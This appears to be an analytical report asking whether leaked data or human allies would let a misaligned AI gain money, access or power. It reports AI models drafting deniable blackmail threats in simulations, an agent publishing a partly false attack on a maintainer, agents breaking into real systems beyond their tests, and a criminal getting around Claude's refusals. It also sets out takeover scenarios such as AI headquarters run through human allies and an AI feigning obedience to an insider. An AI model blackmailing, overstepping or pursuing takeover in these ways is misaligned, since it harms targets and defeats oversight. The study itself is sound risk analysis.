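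In the second, a company director wanted a fellow board member's vote on an executive's pay. The model found a confidential personnel note about an inquiry into the board member's undisclosed relationship with a former subordinate. Rules in the note barred anyone from using it in board discussions. The model told the director that she had "immense leverage" and drafted a message that the board member would read as a threat but would look harmless to anyone else.

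In both simulations, the user wanted the leverage and the model had no bad purpose of its own. The researchers were also looking for failures, and two transcripts can't show how common this behavior is. But the second case closely resembles the commission example. The model found a damaging fact among ordinary files, identified how it could affect one person's vote, and worded a threat that its sender could deny. A misaligned AI would need the same skills to blackmail someone using similar files.

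### The agent MJ Rathbun

The best-known case outside a simulation is an AI agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer who had rejected its code in February 2026. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, looked through his past contributions and, according to his account in PC Gamer, searched the wider internet for personal information about him. It then published a post of about 1,100 words, some of it false, that accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice.

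Shambaugh had his personal information removed from data brokers' files before the incident, so the case can't show what the agent would have done with it. The agent also published its accusations without first threatening to, which left it no secret to trade for his cooperation, so this was not strictly blackmail.

Outsiders cannot be sure how far the agent acted alone. Activity records that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog show it working at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. The round-the-clock activity makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but a person could have given one instruction and left the rest to the agent.

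The agent's operator, writing anonymously, described it as a kind of social experiment. The operator said they mostly sent messages of five to ten words, often told the agent to respond to people without asking first, and neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down, but also one not to leak private information. Because the agent could edit this file, the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

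Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's direction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI. These are one person's judgments, though he has studied the evidence closely. The operator has a reason to play down their part, and the only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub, where it submitted its code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) accordingly says the agent "allegedly" published the post. If the operator approved the attack, then a human used an AI to harass someone, and the case is weak evidence of what an AI would do alone.

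The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the change whoever had written it. Even if Shambaugh had given in, his colleagues could have removed the code. The agent published an apology, and it went inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked its operator to shut it down.

The agent's post did some damage to Shambaugh's reputation. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link to the post without reading his reply. Gizmodo, by contrast, called the agent's argument "fairly unconvincing". Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he recognized at once that he was dealing with an AI and could spend hours that day writing a response. Someone who thought an obsessive stranger had written the post might have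 been much more frightened.

### How often people give in

Intelligence services have strong reasons to find out whether threats produce reliable helpers, and they have rarely recruited by coercion. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, examined 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses since 1947. Of the 67 who began spying in 1990 or later, 60 percent had volunteered. Money was a motive for 28 percent and divided loyalties for 22 percent. Grievances and the wish to please someone were less common motives.

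An earlier study in the same series found that, of 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990, 17 acted solely or mainly out of ideology or allegiance and 10 solely or mainly for money (The Washington Times, 2008). The remaining 10 are a rough upper limit on how many spied mainly because they were coerced. The true number was probably much lower, because the other motives also included thrill-seeking and currying favor.

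These studies count only spies who became publicly known, so they leave out coerced spies who were never caught. They also leave out failed blackmail attempts, where the target reported the threat and never spied. The figures also don't show how often threats succeed. Intelligence services may seldom threaten people because they can find willing collaborators, who need less watching.

Ordinary criminals threaten far more people. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints in 2025, of which 89,129, or about 9 percent, were for extortion (IC3 2026). Victims reported losing $122.5 million to extortion, according to CyberScoop, which is only 0.6 percent of the $20.9 billion in total losses. The average loss was about $1,400 per extortion complaint, compared with $20,699 for all complaints.

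The FBI also received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of the victim. It referred more than 5,700 of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The money lost is a poor measure of the harm to these victims.

The averages suggest that most people who report extortion lose little money, but they don't show what share of all victims pay. Victims who pay to keep a secret have a good reason not to tell the FBI, and those who ignore an obvious bluff may not bother to report it. A case from Finland comes much closer to showing how often victims pay.

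In 2018, a hacker broke into the records of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. Two years later, after the company refused to pay a ransom, he emailed its patients and threatened to publish their therapy notes. He demanded 200 euros from each patient, or 500 if they did not pay within a day. Some 22,000 people reported the threats, according to Finnish police cited in Krebs on Security's *Hacker Charged With Extorting Online Psychotherapy Service* (2022). Prosecutors quoted by Newsday said about 20 paid. The court convicted him of 20,745 counts of attempted aggravated blackmail and 20 counts of aggravated blackmail, Dark Reading reported.

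So about one person in a thousand paid a fairly small sum to protect some of the most sensitive records that exist. At 200 to 500 euros each, 20 payments total 4,000 to 10,000 euros. Some patients may have paid without telling anyone, but even ten times as many payments would bring the rate to only 1 percent.

The rate might be higher in other cases. The blackmailer had already begun publishing records, so patients had little reason to believe that paying would protect them. They also knew that thousands of others were in the same position, which probably made it easier to go to the police. A commissioner who gets a private message about her secret has neither of these reasons to refuse. But the blackmailer asked the patients only for money, and a demand to betray a public office is much harder to accept.

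### Why threats are a poor way to control people

A simple model shows what a blackmailer has to achieve. Let *H* be the harm that exposure would do to the target and *C* the cost of obeying. Let *r* be the chance of exposure if the target refuses and *s* the chance of exposure if the target obeys. A target who weighs only these things will obey if

(*r* − *s*) × *H* > *C*.

However damaging a secret is, blackmail works only if the target believes that obeying will make exposure much less likely. In the Finnish case, many patients probably thought the blackmailer was about as likely to publish their records whether or not they paid. They were right to doubt him, because BBC's *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients* reports that he eventually published everything. An AI would have the same difficulty, because it can't prove that it has deleted its last copy of a file, and targets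 have little reason to trust a promise from an anonymous sender.

The target can also weaken the threat. If a commissioner tells her husband about an affair herself, *H* falls, and the blackmailer can't raise it again. If she goes to the police, she may get protection and advice, and investigators can try to trace the blackmailer's message. If she instead sells her vote to keep the affair quiet, she commits a worse offense than the one she was hiding, and the blackmailer knows about both. This may trap her, but if she expects further demands, it gives her a strong reason to refuse the first.

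Blackmail victims can most easily pretend to obey when the blackmailer can't check their work. A commissioner's vote is public, so the AI would know at once whether she had complied. But an engineer told to weaken a monitoring system could report success while helping the security team study whoever was giving the orders. An AI that depends on staying unnoticed would be worse off with a false helper than with none. Lasting control would require many tasks that the AI can't check, and each new demand would give the engineer another chance to tell someone.

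A threat also gives clues about who sent it. Any criminal might demand money, but a demand to vote against a particular rule on electricity for data centers points to the few parties that would benefit. In the 2025 experiment, the model threatened the man who was about to replace it, using his own company's email system. He could have exposed the threat by forwarding the message to a colleague. The researchers did not test how real executives would respond, so the 96 percent figure measures only how often the model attempted blackmail.

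Threats are more useful to an AI that needs the target to act only once and would keep the benefit even if the target later confessed. If an engineer copied a model to a computer outside the company's control, a confession the next morning might come too late. A threat that delayed a shutdown by a few hours could also be enough if the AI was ready to use that time. In either case, the target would only have to panic briefly. This danger is much more limited than an AI running an organization through frightened officials, but more plausible.

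Intimidation, unlike blackmail, doesn't require a secret. If a commissioner received a message that mentioned her home address and her daughter's school, she would think somebody had been watching her family. An AI with no human accomplice could not carry out a physical threat, but she would have no way of knowing that. Ordinary commercial data is more useful for intimidation than for blackmail, because it often includes addresses and relatives but seldom proof of a scandal. The police would probably get involved, though, and a frightened commissioner could ask for protection or postpone the vote without doing what the AI wanted.

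### Thousands of threats at once

A low success rate might be enough for an AI that could threaten many people. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* summarizes Shambaugh's warning that one person with a hundred agents could target thousands. The agents could search the files, write the messages and follow up on replies for every target. At the Finnish rate of one in a thousand, 20,000 threats would make about 20 people give in.

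Threatening more people also makes it more likely that someone will report the threat. Suppose each target has a 10 percent chance of obeying and a 20 percent chance of going to the police, independently of the others. If the AI threatens 20 people, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, and the chance that nobody reports it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. These rates are invented and generous to the blackmailer, since in Finland there were roughly 1,100 reports for every known payment.

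Reporting blackmail doesn't necessarily stop it. Finnish prosecutors charged the Vastaamo blackmailer about two years after he messaged patients, and a mistake he made had helped police find a server he owned. An AI already running somewhere its developers couldn't reach might be able to ignore the police for a while. But the first victims to speak up would warn the others, and a wave of similar messages would give companies a reason to search for the system sending them.

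Threatening many people at once is also less useful for gaining power than for making money. Any patient could pay the 200 euros, but an AI trying to take control needs particular people, such as those who can approve a transfer, change a safeguard or cast a deciding vote. If one in a thousand people gives in, the chance that at least one of the five commissioners would is about 0.5 percent. The AI would have better odds with a large group in which any member could help, such as several hundred technicians with access to the same data center. Even if one of them gave in, the AI would have to get what it wanted before the others raised the alarm.

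### If the AI can invent the secret

A blackmailer who can make a convincing fake recording of an affair doesn't need to find a real one, so stolen secrets add less leverage as fabrication improves. Fakes also give the AI something to use against people with nothing to hide. The threat works if the target thinks enough people will believe the fake before anyone disproves it.

The MJ Rathbun case offers some support for this. The agent's post persuaded many readers despite its false claims, and Shambaugh points out that checking such claims takes far more work than making them. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that included quotations an AI had invented and attributed to him. The site retracted the article and its reporter apologized, but only after Shambaugh noticed the quotations and complained.

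Fabrication also weakens blackmail in general. As people come to expect fakes, a target can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and exposing a true secret does less harm. An AI would then need evidence that others can check, such as original messages or records from several independent sources. A commissioner's real correspondence would become more useful for blackmail, and a data broker's guess about her private life would be of almost no use.

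Personal data could still make a fake more believable. A false story about a hotel meeting is more convincing if the commissioner really was in that city that night, and an AI could get the date from a record of her phone's movements. But the same record could clear her if it showed that her phone was somewhere else that night.

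## Would leaked data get an AI money, accounts or access to computer systems?

Persuasion and blackmail both depend on how the target responds. A commissioner can ignore a letter or report a threat to the police, but an AI with the password to her email account doesn't need her cooperation, and she may never notice. An AI can log in, read and send messages, and make payments without a body, so turning a leaked record into a real effect takes fewer steps here than with other uses of personal data.

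### What each kind of leak is good for

Credentials prove to a computer system that someone is allowed in. They include passwords and the long codes, called keys and tokens, that programs use to reach other programs or to keep a person logged in. Anyone who holds a working credential can usually do whatever its owner can, so an AI would gain much more from the login of an engineer who runs servers than from a commissioner's shopping account.

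Identity records such as Social Security numbers, birth dates and scanned passports help someone pose as a real person to a bank or government office. An AI without a legal identity would need to do this.

Internal documents, such as emails, invoices and staff lists, rarely give access to accounts or systems by themselves. But an AI could learn from them who approves payments, which suppliers a company owes, and how its managers write to each other.

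### How often break-ins start with stolen credentials

The US telecoms company Verizon publishes a widely used yearly study of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. For the first time in the study's 19 years, stolen credentials were not the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of about 20,000 breaches and through stolen credentials in 13 percent, down from 22 percent a year earlier. Descope, a company that sells login software, points out that Verizon counted some of the credential cases under a new category. By the previous year's method, the share would have been 16 percent.

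Those figures cover only the first step of a breach. Attackers used credentials at some stage in 39 percent of breaches, according to Passwork, which sells a password manager. An intruder who enters through a flaw may find passwords or keys inside and use them to go further. The 39 percent includes both passwords from old leaks and passwords the attacker had just stolen, so it is a poor measure of how useful old leaks are.

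AI does not explain most of the change. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers mainly blame organizations for falling behind in fixing known flaws. The attackers who did use AI mostly used it to do familiar things faster and on a larger scale, according to SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*. But the data end in October 2025, before the release of the models that are best at finding flaws.

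### What impersonation earns

The FBI and the FTC publish totals of what American victims report losing. CyberScoop reports that business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a company's payment, cost almost $3.05 billion in 2025. The FBI's figures for other categories come from its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FTC received more than a million reports of imposter scams, and *Imposter Scams Led Fraud Reports to the FTC for Fifth Straight Year* (Agostino, 2026) breaks down the losses.

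| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | Reported to |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | FBI |
| Personal data breach | $1.3 billion | FBI |
| Posing as the government | $798 million | FBI |
| All imposter scams | $3.5 billion | FTC |
| of which posing as a business | $1 billion | FTC |
| of which posing as the government | $920 million | FTC |

The two agencies' figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Most of the imposter scams reported to the FTC cost the victim nothing. The FTC also received more than 1.3 million reports of identity theft, most often involving credit cards, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*.

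These totals don't show how many of the criminals used leaked data, or how much less they would have made without it. Someone posing as a bank can send the same message to a million strangers, so leaked records probably matter more for business email compromise, where the criminal has to sound like a particular person writing about a particular payment.

In 2025 the FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time. It linked AI to more than 22,000 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That is about 4 percent of all losses reported to the FBI. The true share is probably higher, because many victims can't tell whether an AI wrote the message that fooled them.

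### What AI has done under human direction

In 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from organizations including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. At least 17 organizations may have been affected in one month, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's own figures. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Claude also drew up other ways to profit, such as selling the data or extorting the people named in it.

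The criminal set the goal, wrote standing instructions and falsely described the work as authorized security testing. Claude chose which data to take and how to word the threats. The case shows that an AI can turn stolen documents into a tailored demand, but Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid, so it is unclear whether the tailoring worked.

A second campaign needed less human effort. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to spy on about 30 organizations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of break-ins. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

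The operators used those minutes for the most important decisions. They picked the targets and approved each move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a target's systems, and the choice of what to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Some independent researchers disputed Anthropic's account because it included no technical evidence they could examine.

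The evidence for a third case is firmer because researchers recovered records from the attacker's own servers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that one person used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker stole up to 150 gigabytes of data, including government employees' credentials and 195 million taxpayer records, according to figures from the security company Gambit cited in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Mexico has far fewer than 195 million people, so the count must include duplicates, companies or dead people.

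This attacker was much more active than the spies, writing 1,088 prompts from which Claude carried out 5,317 commands, or about five per prompt. GPT-4.1 analyzed the stolen data, and the attacker used its analysis to give Claude new tasks. Claude had refused at first, so the attacker had to get around its safeguards.

In more recent cases, AI has done more of the work with stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. Most of their intrusions began with compromised credentials. One affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another obtained more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In most of the operations Anthropic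 describes, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anthropic selected these cases as the most notable, so they are not typical of criminals who use AI.

A misaligned AI could do without some of what these people contributed. It would have its own goal, and nobody would have to trick it into cooperating. Choosing targets took the spies little time. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organize AI agents' work rather than by technical skill. Agents are beginning to do this organizing too. In some of the 2026 cases, one lead agent divided the work among many others.

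### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. The agent ran on OpenAI's models and was supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. It attacked Hugging Face to find the test answers, taking about 17,600 actions over four days, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Breaks into Hugging Face Systems in Unprecedented Cyber Incident* (2026).

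ThreatCluster, which compiles other outlets' stories, also reports that a leaked password gave the agent access to several of the company's systems. This would be the clearest example of an AI using leaked data on its own, but there is little evidence for it. Hugging Face traces the start of the intrusion to its data-processing software, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the agents exploiting flaws first and stealing credentials afterward. The agent probably didn't get in with a password, though one may have helped it go further.

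Anthropic then found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude's code reached a security company's computers and took credentials that opened more of its systems. In another, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. This model stopped attacking one system after identifying it as unrelated to the test. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026.

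The models seem to have been trying to finish their assigned tests rather than gain power, but these incidents show that an AI can find credentials and use them against a target that no person chose. The models generally got the credentials from the systems they had entered, so they did not need to buy or download leaked passwords first.

### How much a leaked password adds

Let *f* be the chance that an AI can get into a system through a software flaw, and *c* the chance that a leaked credential works. If the two are independent, the credential raises the AI's chance of getting in by

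[1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)] − *f* = *c*(1 − *f*).

The better an AI is at finding security flaws, the less it gains from a leaked password. Suppose, using invented figures, that a leaked password has a 30 percent chance of working. It would add 27 percentage points to the chance of getting in for an AI with a 10 percent chance of finding a usable flaw, but only 6 points for one with an 80 percent chance.

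AI has recently become much better at exploiting software flaws. On one set of tests involving the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2 working attacks, while Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos produced 181, according to Check Point Research. But defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. If they fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, *f* will fall and passwords will become more valuable again. At present, attackers can be very quick. Check Point describes one flaw they exploited within 12 hours of its publication.

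Defenders can also lower *c*. People change their passwords, and many services now ask for a second factor, such as a code from a phone. A second factor protects only the login, as SpyCloud notes, so someone who steals a token from a person already logged in may not need it. But tokens usually expire or get replaced, so an old collection is of little use.

An old leak may still be useful against a large organization, because one working password could be enough to get in. If an AI has old passwords for 300 employees and each has a 1 percent chance of still working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. That calculation assumes the passwords fail independently, but if the organization starts requiring a second factor from everyone, all 300 could become useless on the same day. The commission agent would have far fewer chances, because it is trying to get into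 the email of five particular people.

### What a rogue AI could earn

METR estimated in 2024 that rogue AIs could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the market for business email compromise. Five percent of the losses from this fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 is about $150 million. The FBI counts only what victims report to it, so the estimate still looks reasonable if AIs could capture that share.

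It is unclear whether an AI could make money from leaked data without human help. The FBI linked AI to just over $30 million of business email compromise losses in 2025, about 1 percent of the total, and human criminals presumably ran most of those schemes. The true share would be higher if some uses of AI went unrecognized. Extortion looks less lucrative. If all 17 victims of a 2025 extortion campaign that used Claude had paid, the total would have been between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Victims reported only $32.3 million in ransomware losses to the FBI that year.

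A rogue AI would also have to collect the money. Most of the money lost to business email compromise is sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop, so someone must hold the receiving account. Identity records might help an AI open one, but the bank could freeze it once the victim complained. The extortionist asked for Bitcoin, which doesn't require a bank account, but a company's accounts department is unlikely to pay an ordinary invoice that way.

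An AI could also make money without any leaked data. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using more than 4,700 AI personas on its dating apps. Over two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human and kept track of which users suspected otherwise. The users had joined the apps themselves, so the studio didn't need files on them. It still needed gig workers to handle the live video calls and social media contacts that the AI couldn't, with about one real person for every three AI personas. Anthropic doesn't report what the studio earned.

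An AI with stolen credentials might not need to earn money. One attacker used a victim's key to a commercial AI service for about three weeks, and another ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic notes that thieves can sell such keys, use them to get computing at someone else's expense, and make their activity look like the owner's. But the keys would give a misaligned AI limited independence, because a key to Anthropic's service runs Anthropic's models on computers that Anthropic monitors and can cut off. To run a copy of itself elsewhere, the AI would need its own model files and control of suitable servers.

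### Which leaks keep their value as AI improves

Old passwords will probably lose the most value, because AI is getting better at breaking into systems without them and organizations keep replacing them. Fresh keys and tokens will remain useful, but an AI that can steal them from inside a system gains little from older ones that someone else collected.

Identity records stay useful longer because a person can't change her birth date and seldom gets a new Social Security number. An AI will also continue to lack a legal identity of its own, however capable it becomes. But so many of these records have leaked that a bank has little reason to treat knowing them as proof of identity. As banks rely more on live checks or on a customer's past behavior, an AI will be able to open fewer accounts with a stolen number.

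Internal documents are the type of leaked data most likely to become more valuable. An AI can't work out from general knowledge which invoice a company is about to pay, and human thieves rarely had time to read everything they stole. Check Point describes a commercial fraud service whose language models go through up to 5,000 of a victim's emails and draft payment requests in the victim's style. Documents go out of date, but the supplier relationships and approval chains they describe may last for years.

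An AI that already works inside a company may gain nothing from a leak of that company's documents, since it can read the current versions. Leaks from other organizations would help it more. The commission agent would get little from a commissioner's ten-year-old password, but a leaked memo from the commission's lawyers might reveal a weakness in the rule that the agent could use to delay the vote.

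## Would data or human collaborators add more to an AI's power?

A leaked memo might show an AI a legal weakness in a commission's rule, but the AI can't take the commission to court. It would need a company or person with the right to sue and a lawyer to sign the papers, and data brokers don't provide either. How much data or a collaborator adds depends on what the AI is missing.

### What people can supply

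People can act physically, for example by unplugging a machine, carrying a hard drive out of a building or changing the locks. The commission agent could learn from records which building houses the commission's servers and still have no way to touch them.

People can also own property, sign contracts, hold bank accounts and sue. An AI agent has no legal identity, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains, so any contract it makes has to belong to someone else, such as its developer or the company whose account it uses.

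A stolen password gives an AI part of the access that an institution's trusted employees have. An employee can also get a new password when the old one stops working, explain away an odd request, and hear about an investigation before anyone has written it down.

Authority over others is the hardest of a human collaborator's advantages to imitate. Someone posing as a manager by email may get one payment approved, but a real manager can keep waiving security reviews and moving skeptical teams to other work for years.

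### Allies who hold property and servers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people, and he gave human allies a large part in his scenario. He first assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers used for training could then supply 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

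People would still own the machines and could switch them off, so the AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and make plans out of people's reach. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the property in their own names, using money or inventions that the AIs gave them. The authorities would find the headquarters hard to notice or act against because it would officially be human property. Karnofsky thinks AIs could win such allies through deception, threats, or honest promises to treat them better once the AIs were in charge.

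In this argument, the allies are needed mainly to sign a lease. Karnofsky doesn't consider them indispensable, since an AI might instead hide its activity on its own company's servers or pose as a customer to rent computing power, which seldom requires anyone to show up in person. Leaked identity records could help the AI pose as a customer, so data can sometimes replace an ally who is needed only to sign.

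The argument starts from the assumption that a huge number of AIs share a goal and coordinate against people. If their goals differed, some might report the others. People would also have a strong reason to unite once they saw what was happening, so allies matter most early on, while the effort is still secret.

### What an AI and a powerful insider could offer each other

A tenant with a clean record is a minor ally for an AI. The most powerful allies are heads of state, military officials and the executives of leading AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how one of these people, or a small group, could use AI to seize a country.

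There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, provided that the rest of the army didn't intervene, but that is still a thousand soldiers or more. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers remain loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A would-be dictator has to persuade many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot.

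Forethought describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle for an insider. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone. An executive could have AI systems built with a secret loyalty to that executive, which they would pass on to the later systems they helped design. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had weaker systems.

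In return, the AI would get things it could not easily take. A head of state can order an army to adopt it. A chief executive can give it more computing power, and can demand to use it without monitoring because monitoring slows the work. Forethought is mainly worried about AI that obeys the insider, but it also considers a misaligned AI that only appears to. A coup using such a system might succeed only until the AI took power for itself. An insider who had replaced the staff with AI would also have removed the people most likely to notice the misalignment.

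The insider in that story knowingly commits treason but unwittingly helps the AI, believing that the AI is helping them. Such an insider may be the most valuable collaborator an AI could have. The AI wouldn't have to reveal its goals, make a threat or find a recruit, since the insider would come to it. It would only have to look obedient, because few people would stage a coup with an AI they knew to be misaligned.

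These scenarios require AI well beyond the systems of early 2025, and most of the military ones also require armies to have handed much of their fighting to machines. Detailed personal data might help a new regime find its opponents, but no amount of it would have given the AI command of an army.

### Public support, or no recruits at all

An AI might instead seek many weakly committed supporters. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines an AI that can shape people's beliefs but can't seize power stations or data centers without seriously risking a shutdown. The essay argues that the AI's best strategy would be to build a movement whose members would object to shutting it down. Some members might revere the AI, but others might only like the prosperity it brought or expect it to win.

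Such a movement could provide money, votes and legal standing with hardly any conspirators, because most members would not know the AI's ultimate goals. Personal data would probably add little, because it added little in the large trials of political persuasion.

The essay calls itself "very uncertain", with good reason. Its argument assumes that AI will spend a long time good at influencing people but unable to take over directly. It also assumes one dominant AI, since with several rivals, one would probably try something faster. The essay scores present conditions at only 2 out of 10 on the second assumption, and gives AI's current ability to influence beliefs 3 out of 10. A public movement would also attract public opponents, who would have every reason to question the AI's aims.

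MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published *Takeover Not Required* in March 2025. The essay, which represents only its author's views, argues that an AI would need neither a movement nor recruits because people will willingly hand over control when automation is profitable. It compares two investment firms with equally good AIs. One has a team check every trade the AI recommends, and the other just follows the recommendations. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more.

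Removing AI then becomes harder with each improvement. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and saved 100 without it, removing the AI means letting 100 more people die each week. The essay says governments are unlikely ever to agree to a general shutdown. It notes that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute, but after an outcry it settled for one minute of voluntarily dimmed lights.

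If this is right, data and human collaborators would both add less to an AI's power. An AI that already runs the power grid has little use for a data broker's file on the grid's engineers or for a bribed engineer. The essay is persuasive about why organizations will adopt AI quickly, but less persuasive about why they could never partly reverse course. The trading example leaves out the possibility that the second firm's AI loses everything, after which its clients, insurers and regulators would all want someone checking the trades. The argument also applies only to AI that people have chosen to trust. An AI that its developers have begun to suspect, or one running without permission, can't wait for people to put it in charge.

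### What happened when agents could hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill and location, or post tasks that people can apply for. Workers send proof of the work, such as a photo, before they get paid, according to heise online's *Rent a human*. More than 500,000 people had registered within weeks, by the site's own count, and Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

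Those totals greatly overstate the number of jobs. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected every public listing on February 20. They found 303, while the homepage advertised 12,049 "bounties". The homepage figure matched the total number of workers wanted, so a listing that sought 500 people for the same small online task counted 500 times. The 303 listings had attracted 50,953 applications.

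Requesters had marked 37 of the listings as completed, but 35 had no worker recorded. Some workers may have done jobs that the site didn't log, because requesters can close a listing by hand. Others may not have been paid. A Wired reporter offered himself for hire on the site for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him a job delivering flowers and marketing material. When he hesitated, it put him off by sending ten messages in 24 hours.

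The site has grown little since the summer. JURIST reported more than 776,000 sign-ups in July, and in early December RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised just over 787,000 profiles. The company has three employees, according to Y Combinator, the startup investor that backs it, and now also gathers data for AI and robotics companies and is testing a laundromat run by an AI.

In a more careful count, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 genuine tasks on May 31. Requesters had already canceled 404 of them. Just under half required someone to act in the physical world, and 31 percent called for proof of identity. Two competing sites had one listing between them.

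It is hard to tell how many of the requesters were AIs. In May, 87 percent of the tasks were labeled "human" and 9 percent were labeled as coming from an agent or bot. But in February, about a third of the listings had come in through channels meant for software, and all of those were labeled "human". People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that AIs wrote the listings. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from people who run or use agents. In one such listing, a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job."

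A misaligned AI could benefit from how many people will apply to do an odd errand for a stranger. In Porto, someone accepted about $10 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, without being told why. But the tasks that people accept are short and harmless, and a worker who would walk in circles might not carry a hard drive out of a building. The AI also needs money in somebody's account, because payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers when a JURIST writer checked. Hired strangers can do physical tasks, but they have no trusted access to an institution and no authority in it.

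### The bribed support staff at Coinbase

In 2025, criminals got trusted access to customer data at Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, by bribing customer-service workers to take it (Fortune, 2025). The workers were overseas contractors whose jobs allowed them to see such records (Paganini, 2025, *Coinbase data breach impacted 69,461 individuals*). The criminals then demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused, and estimated that repairs and customer refunds would cost $180 million to $400 million.

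A few low-paid workers were enough to expose the data of almost 70,000 customers, with no need to break in. An AI with money could in principle have paid the same workers. If they had taken it for an ordinary criminal gang, they would have known they were stealing but not that they were helping an AI. An AI could therefore get inside access without anyone knowing what it was.

The case also shows that collaborators can be a source of data, so counting the stolen records as a gain from data alone would leave out how the criminals got them. The arrangement didn't stay secret, however. Coinbase told customers in its *Notice of Data Breach* that its own monitoring had detected the improper access.

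### How much remote work still needs people

An AI might once have needed collaborators for ordinary desk work too. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how far this is still true by testing AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best score was 2.5 percent at first and, according to Anthropic, 41.3 percent by November 2026.

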